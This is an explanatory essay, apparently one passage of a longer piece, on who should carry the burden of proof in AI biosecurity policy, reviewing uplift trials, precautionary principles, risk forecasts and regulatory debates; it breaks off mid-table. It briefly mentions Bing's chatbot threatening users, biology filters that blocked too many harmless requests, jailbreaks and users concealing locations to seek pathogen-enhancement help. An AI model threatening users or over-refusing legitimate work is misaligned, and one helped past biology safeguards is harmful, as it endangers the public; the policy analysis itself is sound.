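# The burden of proof in AI biosecurity: precaution and evidence-based policy

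## What has to be proved, and what the trials have shown

AI biosecurity deals with the chance that AI models will help someone build a biological weapon. The models are mostly large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They can explain a published method, plan an experiment and suggest why one failed. Biologists use them for this every day, and the worry is that someone who wanted to start an epidemic could do the same. Companies and governments have imposed or proposed restrictions, ranging from filters on certain biology questions to limits on releasing whole models. All of these hinder people doing legitimate research to some degree.

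As of December 2026, nobody has a good measurement of how much AI would help a would-be attacker. Researchers have run experiments, but the results can be interpreted in more than one way. Much of the policy argument is therefore about the burden of proof, that is, which side loses if nobody can show how much AI helps an attacker.

### Burden, standard and the two errors

The burden of proof is the duty to make one's case, and the side that carries it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The prosecution carries it in a criminal trial, so an unsure jury must acquit. The manufacturer carries it for a new medicine, so an unsure regulator keeps the drug off the market. People disagree about which arrangement to copy for AI models that could help people make biological weapons.

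The standard of proof is separate from the burden of proof, and sets how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, while criminal courts ask for proof beyond reasonable doubt. Scientists often want a result that chance alone would produce less than one time in twenty.

In most versions of this dispute, the claim to be proved is about uplift, which is how much better people do at a biological task with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet. The comparison matters because so much information is already online that a model reciting a textbook may give alarming answers but no uplift. Uplift also depends on the person. A model might improve a novice's work from very poor to poor, or save an expert three weeks, and those are different risks.

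Whoever decides whether to restrict a model can make two errors. They can restrict a model that would have done no harm, or release one that helps somebody kill people. The harm from the first error is visible. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, cut the biology blocks on its Claude Fable 5 model by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The company kept its bar on dual-use work (work that could serve medicine or weapons), such as virology and toxicology. The second error is much harder to observe because only an attack or a foiled attempt would reveal it. With the same evidence, a rule that makes one error rarer tends to make the other more common. The reason to run trials is that better evidence can reduce both.

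### Trials on paper and on screen

In a typical trial, researchers set people a task, let some of them use AI models, restrict the rest to the internet, and compare the results. RAND, an American research institute, ran one of the first, which Mouton, Lucas and Guest published in 2024 as *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Thirty-six people, some of them experts, drew up plans for an attack. Plans made with one model scored slightly lower than those made without AI, and plans made with another scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The models are now several generations old. They were also public versions whose safeguards hindered the participants, so the result doesn't separate the models' abilities from the effect of their safeguards.

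OpenAI partly avoided that problem the same year by giving participants in its own trial research versions of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. The trial involved 50 experts with doctorates and 50 students. Accuracy scores rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the experts and by 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

By 2026 the evidence on desk work had changed. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from non-technical fields alternated between working with and without models. The other 47, who could program, typically did one long task, either with or without models. Those with access could use several leading models from mid-2025 and check one against another.

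Novices with models had an accuracy of over 17%, compared with about 5% for novices without them, a bit more than a threefold rise. The paper's summary describes the assisted novices as 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The effect is still large, and the interval is well above 1, which would mean no difference. On three of the four question sets with expert scores, the assisted novices beat the experts, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

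The one clear exception was a long virology design problem, where access to models brought no gain. The researchers had given everyone the key published paper for that problem, which left less for a model to add. Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so better users could presumably get more out of the same models. Despite the safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information.

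### The laboratory trial

Answering questions about biology is not the same as doing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices with that work. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, with minimal laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received goals but no instructions. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so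 refusals, which were a problem in the RAND study, are unlikely to explain the results.

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them. AI made no detectable difference on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance.

That is weak evidence, because nine successes are too few to compare. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. They later calculated that a trial with so few successes had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

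Other measures suggest that the models helped somewhat. Participants with models succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance), and they succeeded at that task about six days sooner. A larger share of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But people who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells, and the models often gave wrong answers on the cloning task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that AI was helping them, while those without became more convinced that it would have helped.

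The two 2026 trials conflict less than they appear to, because a model can raise someone's test score considerably before it does much to improve their lab work. Hong and colleagues point out that a novice may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and that a skill such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

### One interval, two verdicts

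Because the data were limited, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They chose this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. They estimated that people with AI succeed 1.42 times as often as people without it on a "typical" task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range, which runs from AI users succeeding about a quarter less often to succeeding more than two and a half times as often.

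The trial's interval includes both 1 (no uplift) and 2 (a doubling of success), so the same result can lead to different decisions depending on who bears the burden of proof. If the law requires a regulator to prove uplift before restricting a model, the model stays on the market. If the law instead requires the developer to rule out a doubling before release, the model cannot be released. Some developers have in effect applied the second rule to themselves, adding safeguards because they could not exclude danger.

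Both failures depend on a demanding standard of proof, however. Hong and colleagues put the probability of at least some improvement at 85.5%. A rough calculation from their interval, which treats the logarithm of the ratio as normally distributed, leaves about a 13% chance of a doubling or more. Relax the standard to "more likely than not" and the verdicts change:

| Who carries the burden | What they must show | Probability | More likely than not | 95% sure |
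|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | AI gives some uplift | 85.5% | Met | Not met |
| Developer | Uplift is less than a doubling | About 87% | Met | Not met |

Under the looser standard, both sides prove their case without contradicting each other, because a modest uplift is more than nothing and less than a doubling. They are then left to argue about how much uplift is too much, which no trial can settle. Hong and colleagues note that the field has no agreed definition of meaningful uplift for novices, and the doubling used here is just a round number.

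They also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The models date from mid-2025, and the participants had four hours of training in using them. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, two obstacles that a real attacker would face and AI might or might not ease.

### Experts and the newest models

Most of the biosecurity specialists interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. Most of the evidence on trained people comes from system cards, in which developers report their own tests of a new model. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic ran trials in which 33 biologists with doctorates wrote protocols for virology work and for catastrophic scenarios. On average, those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 and those with only the internet scored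 0.37, a statistically significant difference, but graders judged none of the plans fully viable. The sample is small and the task was again written, but this is the best sign so far that AI helps people who already know biology.

Anthropic distinguishes two levels of danger. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic already treats several of its models as having done so. To reach the second, which concerns novel weapons, a model would have to replace rare experts. In June 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below the second level but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in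 September, came to the same conclusion about the second level.

The verdict was the same in November for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that these are two versions of one model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for Mythos. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's results from an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on two research scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. Thirteen of 16 participants in the first and 14 of 16 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, while their estimate for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was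 8.4 days. Yet no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

These figures are participants' opinions and graders' estimates, which are weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group. Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in detail, agreed with Anthropic's decision but asked what higher number would have changed it. His complaint is fair, because outsiders cannot tell what standard of proof a company is applying unless it names that number in advance.

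OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, and rates it High for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The nonprofit SecureBio independently tested the model before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the model's score on a test of practical virology as about 61%, compared with 21.6% for experts. The model scored roughly three points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and SecureBio saw no step change in biological capability. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three more tests, including one that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out.

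All of these tests measure the model working alone, and such scores predict uplift poorly. The models in the laboratory trial also did very well on biology tests, but hardly any participants finished the core tasks.

No published trial appears to have put experts through a laboratory test like the one Hong and colleagues gave to novices. Experts already have the manual skills that the novices lacked, so a model's advice might help them more, but they also need less advice. Nobody can say which effect is larger without running such a trial.

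The historical record is also of little help in estimating the risk. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that there have been "less than a couple dozen" biological attacks in history, whereas analysts of cyberattacks have an enormous sample of successes and failures. Attacks remain extremely rare even though the United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year. Perhaps people with the skill almost never have the motive, in which case spreading the skill more widely could be dangerous. Or perhaps knowledge was never the main obstacle, and even a large uplift in a trial would mean few additional attacks. Batalis says it is very hard to tell which is true from so few cases.

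## The case for acting before proof

People who think AI will change who can carry out an attack are not much reassured by how rare past attacks have been. They want safeguards now, before any conclusive trial, and they usually appeal to some form of the precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting against a serious threat before anyone has proved it. Some of these rules require very little, while others would reverse the burden of proof.

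### Weak, strong and catastrophe-limited precaution

The weak version of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit. Under Principle 15, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Whoever proposes a measure must still show that the threat is serious and the measure is cost-effective. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argued against stronger forms of precaution but thought no reasonable person could object to this one.

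Environmentalists meeting at Wingspread, a conference center in Wisconsin, produced a well-known strong version of the precautionary principle in 1998. Their statement covers any activity that threatens human health or the environment, even if the damage would be neither serious nor permanent. It also places the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity "rather than the public". Under that rule, a developer could not release an AI model without showing that it was safe.

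In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower version of the precautionary principle. His paper *A Core Precautionary Principle* defended maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Always following maximin would rule out even crossing a road, so Gardiner limited it to cases where nobody has reliable probabilities, the decision-maker cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could realistically lead to an unacceptable outcome.

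In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) endorsed special precautions against worst cases when a catastrophe is possible. For irreversible harms of unknown size and likelihood, he recommended that society buy an "option" by spending something now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. In a companion paper, *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he added the political reason that officials may delay without good cause when a precaution costs money today and its benefits lie far in the future.

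Most arguments for restricting AI models on biosecurity grounds are of this catastrophe-limited kind, because they single out pandemics from the many harms AI might do. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson explicitly uses maximin, though he writes mainly about human extinction. He argues that regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe, even before anyone can quantify its costs and benefits. The strong version appears in proposals to license AI models as governments license medicines.

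### A harm that nobody can take back

The argument begins with the fact that nobody can undo a pandemic. A contagious pathogen spreads by itself, while people have to organize detection, vaccination and treatment. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes this point in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* and concludes that prevention has to be the main defense until response technology improves.

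A developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can keep a copy and try to remove the safeguards. A company that runs a model on its own computers can correct some mistakes, for example by adding a filter overnight or cutting off a suspicious user. This part of the argument therefore supports demanding more evidence of safety before publishing weights than before offering a model online.

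Finally, the most convincing proof that AI can help someone start an epidemic would be an epidemic that someone started with AI, so a rule adopted only after such proof would come too late. Weaker evidence is available in the meantime. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, mentions five cases disclosed by Anthropic in which people hid their locations and tried to get Claude to help them make pathogens or toxins more dangerous. These cases show that people make such requests, but not that the users meant harm, since a researcher might hide a location just to get access, or that Claude's help would have made a difference.

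Amodei thinks attacks have been rare because people who can make a contagious weapon usually have good careers to lose and seldom want to kill at random. He fears that AI will give this skill to ordinary people who do want to kill at random, by coaching them through weeks or months of work much as technical support helps someone fix a computer.

Amodei considers several objections and thinks the best is that violent people may not want to use biology even if they can, because the work takes patience, the attacker might be infected, and a disease is hard to aim. He would bet that an attack won't happen as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he calls reluctance "very flimsy protection", because even a very rare motive "only has to materialize once". That is a good reason to take a small probability seriously, but it doesn't help estimate the probability.

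Amodei's evidence on uplift is also less settled than his conclusion. He writes that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The 95% interval from the novice laboratory trial that same summer includes a doubling on a typical task but not a tripling. The tests measured different things, so both results may be right.

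In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the biosecurity expert Steph Guerra (2026) made a more limited case. She was responding to an experiment, published in *Science* that August, in which AI models designed new viruses that infect bacteria. She accepts that AI cannot yet design viruses that infect people, and that the experiment needed elite scientists and well-equipped laboratories. These limits give governments time, and she wants them to use it before the capabilities become "undeniably advanced—or worse, demonstrably effective".

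Guerra's proposals include screening synthetic DNA orders, limiting access to some data about viruses, and detecting outbreaks earlier. She acknowledges that limits on data could slow lifesaving research. Early detection is easier to justify under uncertainty because it would help against natural outbreaks even if AI never helped an attacker.

### What safeguards might save

A small chance of a very large loss can justify a precaution, and the usual way to check is to multiply the probability by the loss. The most useful figures come from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

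The researchers then asked how that risk would change if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and how safeguards would then affect it. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives the median forecasts. The last column below assumes that each epidemic kills exactly 100,000 people, the minimum for it to be counted.

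| Scenario | Yearly risk | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 300 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% | 1,250 |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 400 |

In this scenario, the safeguards prevent about 850 expected deaths a year. The paper's abstract also reports a higher risk estimate from the survey, 1.5%, alongside the 0.4%, but the higher figure is for a different scenario, in which AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Subtracting 0.4% from 1.5% would overstate how many deaths the safeguards prevent.

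Suppose the experts overestimated the effect of AI a hundredfold. The increase in risk would be 0.0095 percentage points instead of 0.95, and if the safeguards removed the same share of it, they would prevent about 8.5 expected deaths a year. That might still justify an inexpensive filter, but it would be a small benefit from a rule that seriously slowed medical research.

The result depends just as much on how many people an epidemic would kill. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a central estimate of 2.5 million deaths. With that number, the same safeguards would prevent about 21,000 expected deaths a year, or about 210 after the hundredfold discount. The paper's own model covers only individuals and very small groups. It puts the expected deaths from their attacks at 2,000 a year now and 14,000 if AI became good at coaching people through both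 the laboratory work and the planning. The 90% range for the higher figure is 1,200 to 305,000. Righetti also co-wrote the survey, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

All these savings are conditional on AI giving novices the skills in question. Neither calculation assumes that this has already happened, and the laboratory trial found no sign of a change that large. The 0.4% also depends on companies keeping the weights of leading models private and protecting the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards), and on major economies requiring DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The full 850 therefore cannot be attributed to rules on AI models alone.

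A later survey by the same institute gives some idea of how firm the forecasts are. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 forecasters and experts before and after they learned the results of the laboratory trial. The median participant had expected 27% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. After learning this, participants lowered their median estimate of the yearly risk of a major human-caused outbreak, including one from a laboratory accident, from 0.3% to 0.2%.

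Before the results came out, a quarter of the participants had put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a two-hundredfold spread. A hundredfold discount is therefore well within the range of informed disagreement. The participants agreed that a bigger trial effect should worry people, and their median forecast would be 0.7% if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

### Who produces the evidence

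Waiting for evidence makes sense only if someone is likely to produce it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the available evidence on AI is biased toward missing certain harms. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but published no report on its causes. Researchers study what they can measure, and effects on society are harder to measure than test scores. People can also be misled by a good record. Before the *Challenger* disaster, nine successful launches encouraged engineers to neglect warnings. Much of the research also comes from companies that regulation would affect, or from academics they have funded.

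AI biosecurity has several of these problems. There are far more test scores than laboratory trials, and developers supply most of the evidence on experts. But the bias is not all in one direction, because some of the largest developers also give some of the loudest warnings about biological weapons.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for evidence-based AI policy with the long campaigns against rules on tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer wrote that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action". Casper and colleagues put these quotes next to text from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI safety bill, and ask readers to guess which quote is about which subject.

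The comparison with the tobacco industry rightly shows that a call for more research can be a delaying tactic, but it is weaker as an argument about biological weapons. The industry was casting doubt on strong evidence, whereas the evidence on AI and biological attacks is thin. By 1965, large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General had accepted the link in 1964.

The proposal that follows is more persuasive than the history. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food regulation, an ingredient ban is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they see it as a reason to adopt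 process rules, because these help produce the missing evidence.

They list 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the United States had fully adopted only one as of February 2025, a national AI institute. They expect the objection that paperwork is a burden, and reply that leading developers have already promised to do much of the work. They also address the objection that disclosure leads to heavier rules, answering that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers.

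On this view, more burdensome rules should require a higher standard of proof. A government would need little evidence to require a company to report its biology tests, and much more to ban a model. Reporting would show outsiders only the tests that companies already run, so someone would still have to fund the missing laboratory trial with experts.

### Precaution at Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies have acted without proof. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model crossed the company's danger threshold for biological weapons. It still applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are stricter security measures and safeguards against misuse, because it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models.

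OpenAI had warned that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, as Righetti notes. In July 2025 it rated ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, High for biological capability, although it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Under OpenAI's framework at the time, the rating required the company to have safeguards in place before release.

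In both cases the developer carried the burden of proof, as in the strong version of the principle, but the result was much milder than a ban: the models went on sale with extra protection. Anthropic's includes safety classifiers, which Amodei says make up close to 5% of the total cost of running some models. The filters also sometimes block harmless work, but a company can correct that quickly, as Anthropic did when it loosened Claude Fable 5's biology blocks. This makes them a good example of Sunstein's "option".

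The weakness of this arrangement is that the companies judge themselves and can change their minds. Amodei worries that competitors will save money by removing their classifiers or never installing any, and that other companies will feel pressure to do the same. He argues that voluntary action by one company cannot solve this problem.

### What caution costs

Sunstein's main objection to strong precaution is that it forbids every option, including the precautions themselves. His standard example is the "drug lag". Long testing protects patients from dangerous medicines, but some patients die waiting for good ones, so a regulator told to avoid every possible health risk could neither approve a new drug nor withhold it.

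AI models present the same difficulty. A model that could guide an attacker might also help a scientist develop a vaccine. Natural epidemics kill people too, so restrictions that slowed such research enough could increase total deaths from infectious disease.

Regulation can also cause deaths by making people poorer, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites estimates that one life is lost for every $7 million to $50 million of regulatory cost, including an estimate of $15 million from one of the most careful studies. He stresses that researchers dispute the effect. At $15 million per life, safeguards that save 850 lives a year would cause more deaths than they prevented if they cost over about $13 billion a year. If they save only 8.5 lives a year, the limit is about $130 million, before counting any lost medicines.

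Defenders of precaution can answer that they mean the catastrophe-limited version, which doesn't treat every risk alike. This only partly helps, because maximin gives no clear answer if the worst outcome of releasing a model is an engineered pandemic and the worst outcome of restricting it is a natural pandemic without a vaccine. Gardiner's condition about gains is also hard to meet when the gains include cures for diseases.

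A better reply to Sunstein's objection is to choose precautions that give up very little. A filter on a narrow set of virology questions leaves nearly all medical research unaffected, so the objection barely applies to it. A ban on publishing the weights of advanced models is harder to defend this way because it would affect every user of those models, including the many who have nothing to do with biology.

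### An "FDA for AI"

In late 2025, Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, debated a ban on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They argued directly over who should carry the burden of proof, and much of the argument also applies to biology. Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* provides the transcript.

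Tegmark wants an "FDA for AI", modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration. A company would have to convince independent experts that a powerful system's benefits outweighed its harms before releasing it. The company might have to show, for example, that the system would not teach terrorists to make biological weapons.

His example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He wrongly said that it harmed over 100,000 American babies. The FDA kept the drug off the American market because its reviewer found the safety evidence inadequate, and most of the roughly 10,000 affected children were born in other countries. The correct history supports his argument better, because the manufacturer had the burden of proof and failed to meet it.

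Ball replied that regulators seldom ask anyone to prove a negative. Nobody can prove that an airplane will never crash, so aviation authorities check specific claims, such as that its turbines meet a technical standard. He doubts that anyone could write a similar list of checks for a system as general as an AI model. He also expects that a licensing body would come under pressure to block useful models for other reasons, such as the threat to jobs. In his view, every top-down regime of this kind faces "a high burden of proof".

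Tegmark pointed out that regulators can require proof that risk is below a limit, rather than proof that there is none. He said the builder of a nuclear reactor must calculate that the chance of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. An AI developer could similarly try to show that uplift was below an agreed level. But even the largest public laboratory trial could not rule out a twofold or greater uplift, and companies now release new models every few months. Regulators would find it easier to test whether safeguards stop dangerous requests, which is closer to what Ball says aviation authorities do.

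Ball and Tegmark agreed on more than the format suggested. Ball accepted that lawsuits are a poor remedy for tail risks, which are small probabilities of very large losses, because the damages from a pandemic could bankrupt any company and leave most victims uncompensated. Tegmark accepted that learning from mistakes works well for most technologies, but argued that it fails when even one mistake would do too much harm. For biological risks, Ball prefers controls in the physical world, above all screening DNA orders, which he worked on in government.

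Screening also has gaps. Amodei supports making it mandatory, but cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of a pandemic virus. Guerra notes that some attackers would not need a commercial supplier, and that AI has already designed molecules that escaped screening. Both treat screening as one of several safeguards.

Amodei has since moved closer to Tegmark. In January 2026 he still wanted to start with transparency laws and add targeted rules as the evidence improved, although he thought the time for rules on biological weapons might be near. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for compulsory third-party testing and a government power to block releases. He wrote that earlier legislation might have missed the real risks, but that now "the risks are clearly here". His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find weaknesses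 in computer security, and he wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow".

Amodei also leaves the burden of proof unclear. In one passage, he says the government should block a model that does not meet high safety standards, which puts the burden on the developer. In his list of proposals, he says the government may block a model if it finds the risks unacceptable, which puts the burden on the government. This difference determines whether a model is released when the evidence is inconclusive.

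## The case for requiring evidence before restricting AI models

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would put the burden of proof on the government. They gave their reasons in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. The essay is about human extinction caused by AI, and not all of it applies to biological weapons.

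### Numbers without a method

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that any estimate of the probability of extinction from AI is a subjective judgment, because forecasters have neither a useful reference class (a set of comparable cases) nor a theory from which to calculate it. A car insurer has a reference class, since it can estimate a driver's chance of crashing from records of similar drivers. Astronomers have no records of asteroids ending civilizations, but they can count small impacts and use physics to estimate how often large ones should occur.

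Those judgments vary widely. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the specialists gave figures close to zero. Few participants changed their minds, although they had months to persuade one another.

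Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a forecaster's good record on other questions does not show they can forecast rare events well. Two imaginary forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, while the other never goes below 1% and so reports a one-in-a-million event as one in a hundred. A judge grades them with the logarithmic score, a standard rule that rewards giving a high probability to whatever then happens. The judge would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead.

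So many forecasts are needed because the two forecasters differ only on the rarest 1% of events, and only slightly there. If the lowest probability the second forecaster will give is ε, the average gap between their scores is proportional to ε². The number of forecasts needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so here it is proportional to 1/ε⁴, which is a hundred million when ε is 0.01.

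However, the two forecasters in the example predict different sets of events, so chance variation in the events hides the difference between the forecasters. If both answered the same questions, most of that variation would cancel out, and a rough calculation with the same assumptions suggests that about 100,000 questions would be enough to detect the difference. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Overestimating rare events is therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, although forecasters with a good record on other rare events might not be as accurate about AI.

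They also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to join the groups that make these forecasts. The scoring rule also pushes estimates up, because the penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens is unlimited. A forecaster who considers 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% equally likely to be right should report their average, 0.37%, which is nearly four times the middle figure.

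### Who owes a justification

Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to companies using risk forecasts privately, but they believe a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine and could reasonably accept. Their example is a restriction on publishing model weights, which would heavily burden people who had hoped to use the models. An expert estimate of a 3% risk does little to justify the restriction to those people if the experts cannot explain how they arrived at the number.

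Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the "burden of evidence" is asymmetric. People who want restrictions must defend their estimates, including against the charge of exaggeration. Narayanan and Kapoor don't examine why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because nobody is using low estimates to justify taking away anyone's freedom. They want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

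One reader replied under the essay that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the danger, and it is hard to see how they can know this if nobody can estimate the danger. The reader is right about that claim, but the argument about the burden of proof depends instead on the idea that governments need a better justification for restricting people than for leaving them exposed to a risk. Someone who might die in an epidemic could reasonably reject that idea. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* (2026), a reply to Dean Ball that is also about extinction, starts from the opposite presumption, that society should take serious precautions unless it is reasonably confident that no catastrophe will happen.

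### From extinction to epidemics

Evidence about bioterrorism is easier to gather than evidence about extinction. An attacker would need a motive, instructions, materials and laboratory skill, and researchers can test some of these separately. The novice laboratory trial tested skill, and the MIT study of DNA suppliers tested access to materials. Past attacks and epidemics also provide a reference class, though a poor one.

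Researchers cannot run a trial to measure how many people would attempt a biological attack. The overall risk is roughly that number multiplied by their chance of success, so if the number is uncertain by a factor of 100, the risk is too, however well researchers measure the chance of success. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore still applies to estimates of yearly deaths, but much less to estimates of uplift.

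Forecasters can also build a track record on questions like these. They greatly overestimated how many novices with AI would complete the core tasks in the laboratory trial, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distrust of forecasts. But Narayanan and Kapoor do favor forecasting outcomes that people can check, and checking helped here, because the forecasters lowered their estimates of epidemic risk after seeing the results.

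Another reply is that institutions already price events with little precedent. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and recommends doing the same for the most severe AI risks. This could show how much an attack would cost, but it would not settle how likely one is.

In December 2024, Kapoor applied the demand for evidence to biology in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, written with Peppin, Reuel, Casper and others. The paper reviewed research on language models and specialized biological design tools, found much of it speculative or methodologically weak, and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. The 2026 trials have since filled some of the gaps. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the review, argued two months after it in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based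 AI Policy* against waiting for more evidence before regulating. Researchers who agree that the evidence is thin can evidently still disagree about what to do in the meantime.

### When a restriction needs a stronger case

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan examined restrictions on AI in response to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks that AI's risks justify "extraordinary" regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan are known for arguing that AI will change the economy slowly because companies take time to adopt it. They don't rely on this argument for misuse, because an attacker doesn't have an organization to retrain.

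In their view, an intervention is harder to justify if it responds to anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order. They don't rule out such measures, but the more of these features a measure has, the stronger the case for it must be. In effect, the standard of proof rises with the severity of the restriction. The table applies this standard to four possible biosecurity measures.

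| Measure | Responds to anticipated harm | Burdens people not responsible | Bypasses normal lawmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order banning open-weight models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same ban, passed by Congress | Yes | Yes | No |
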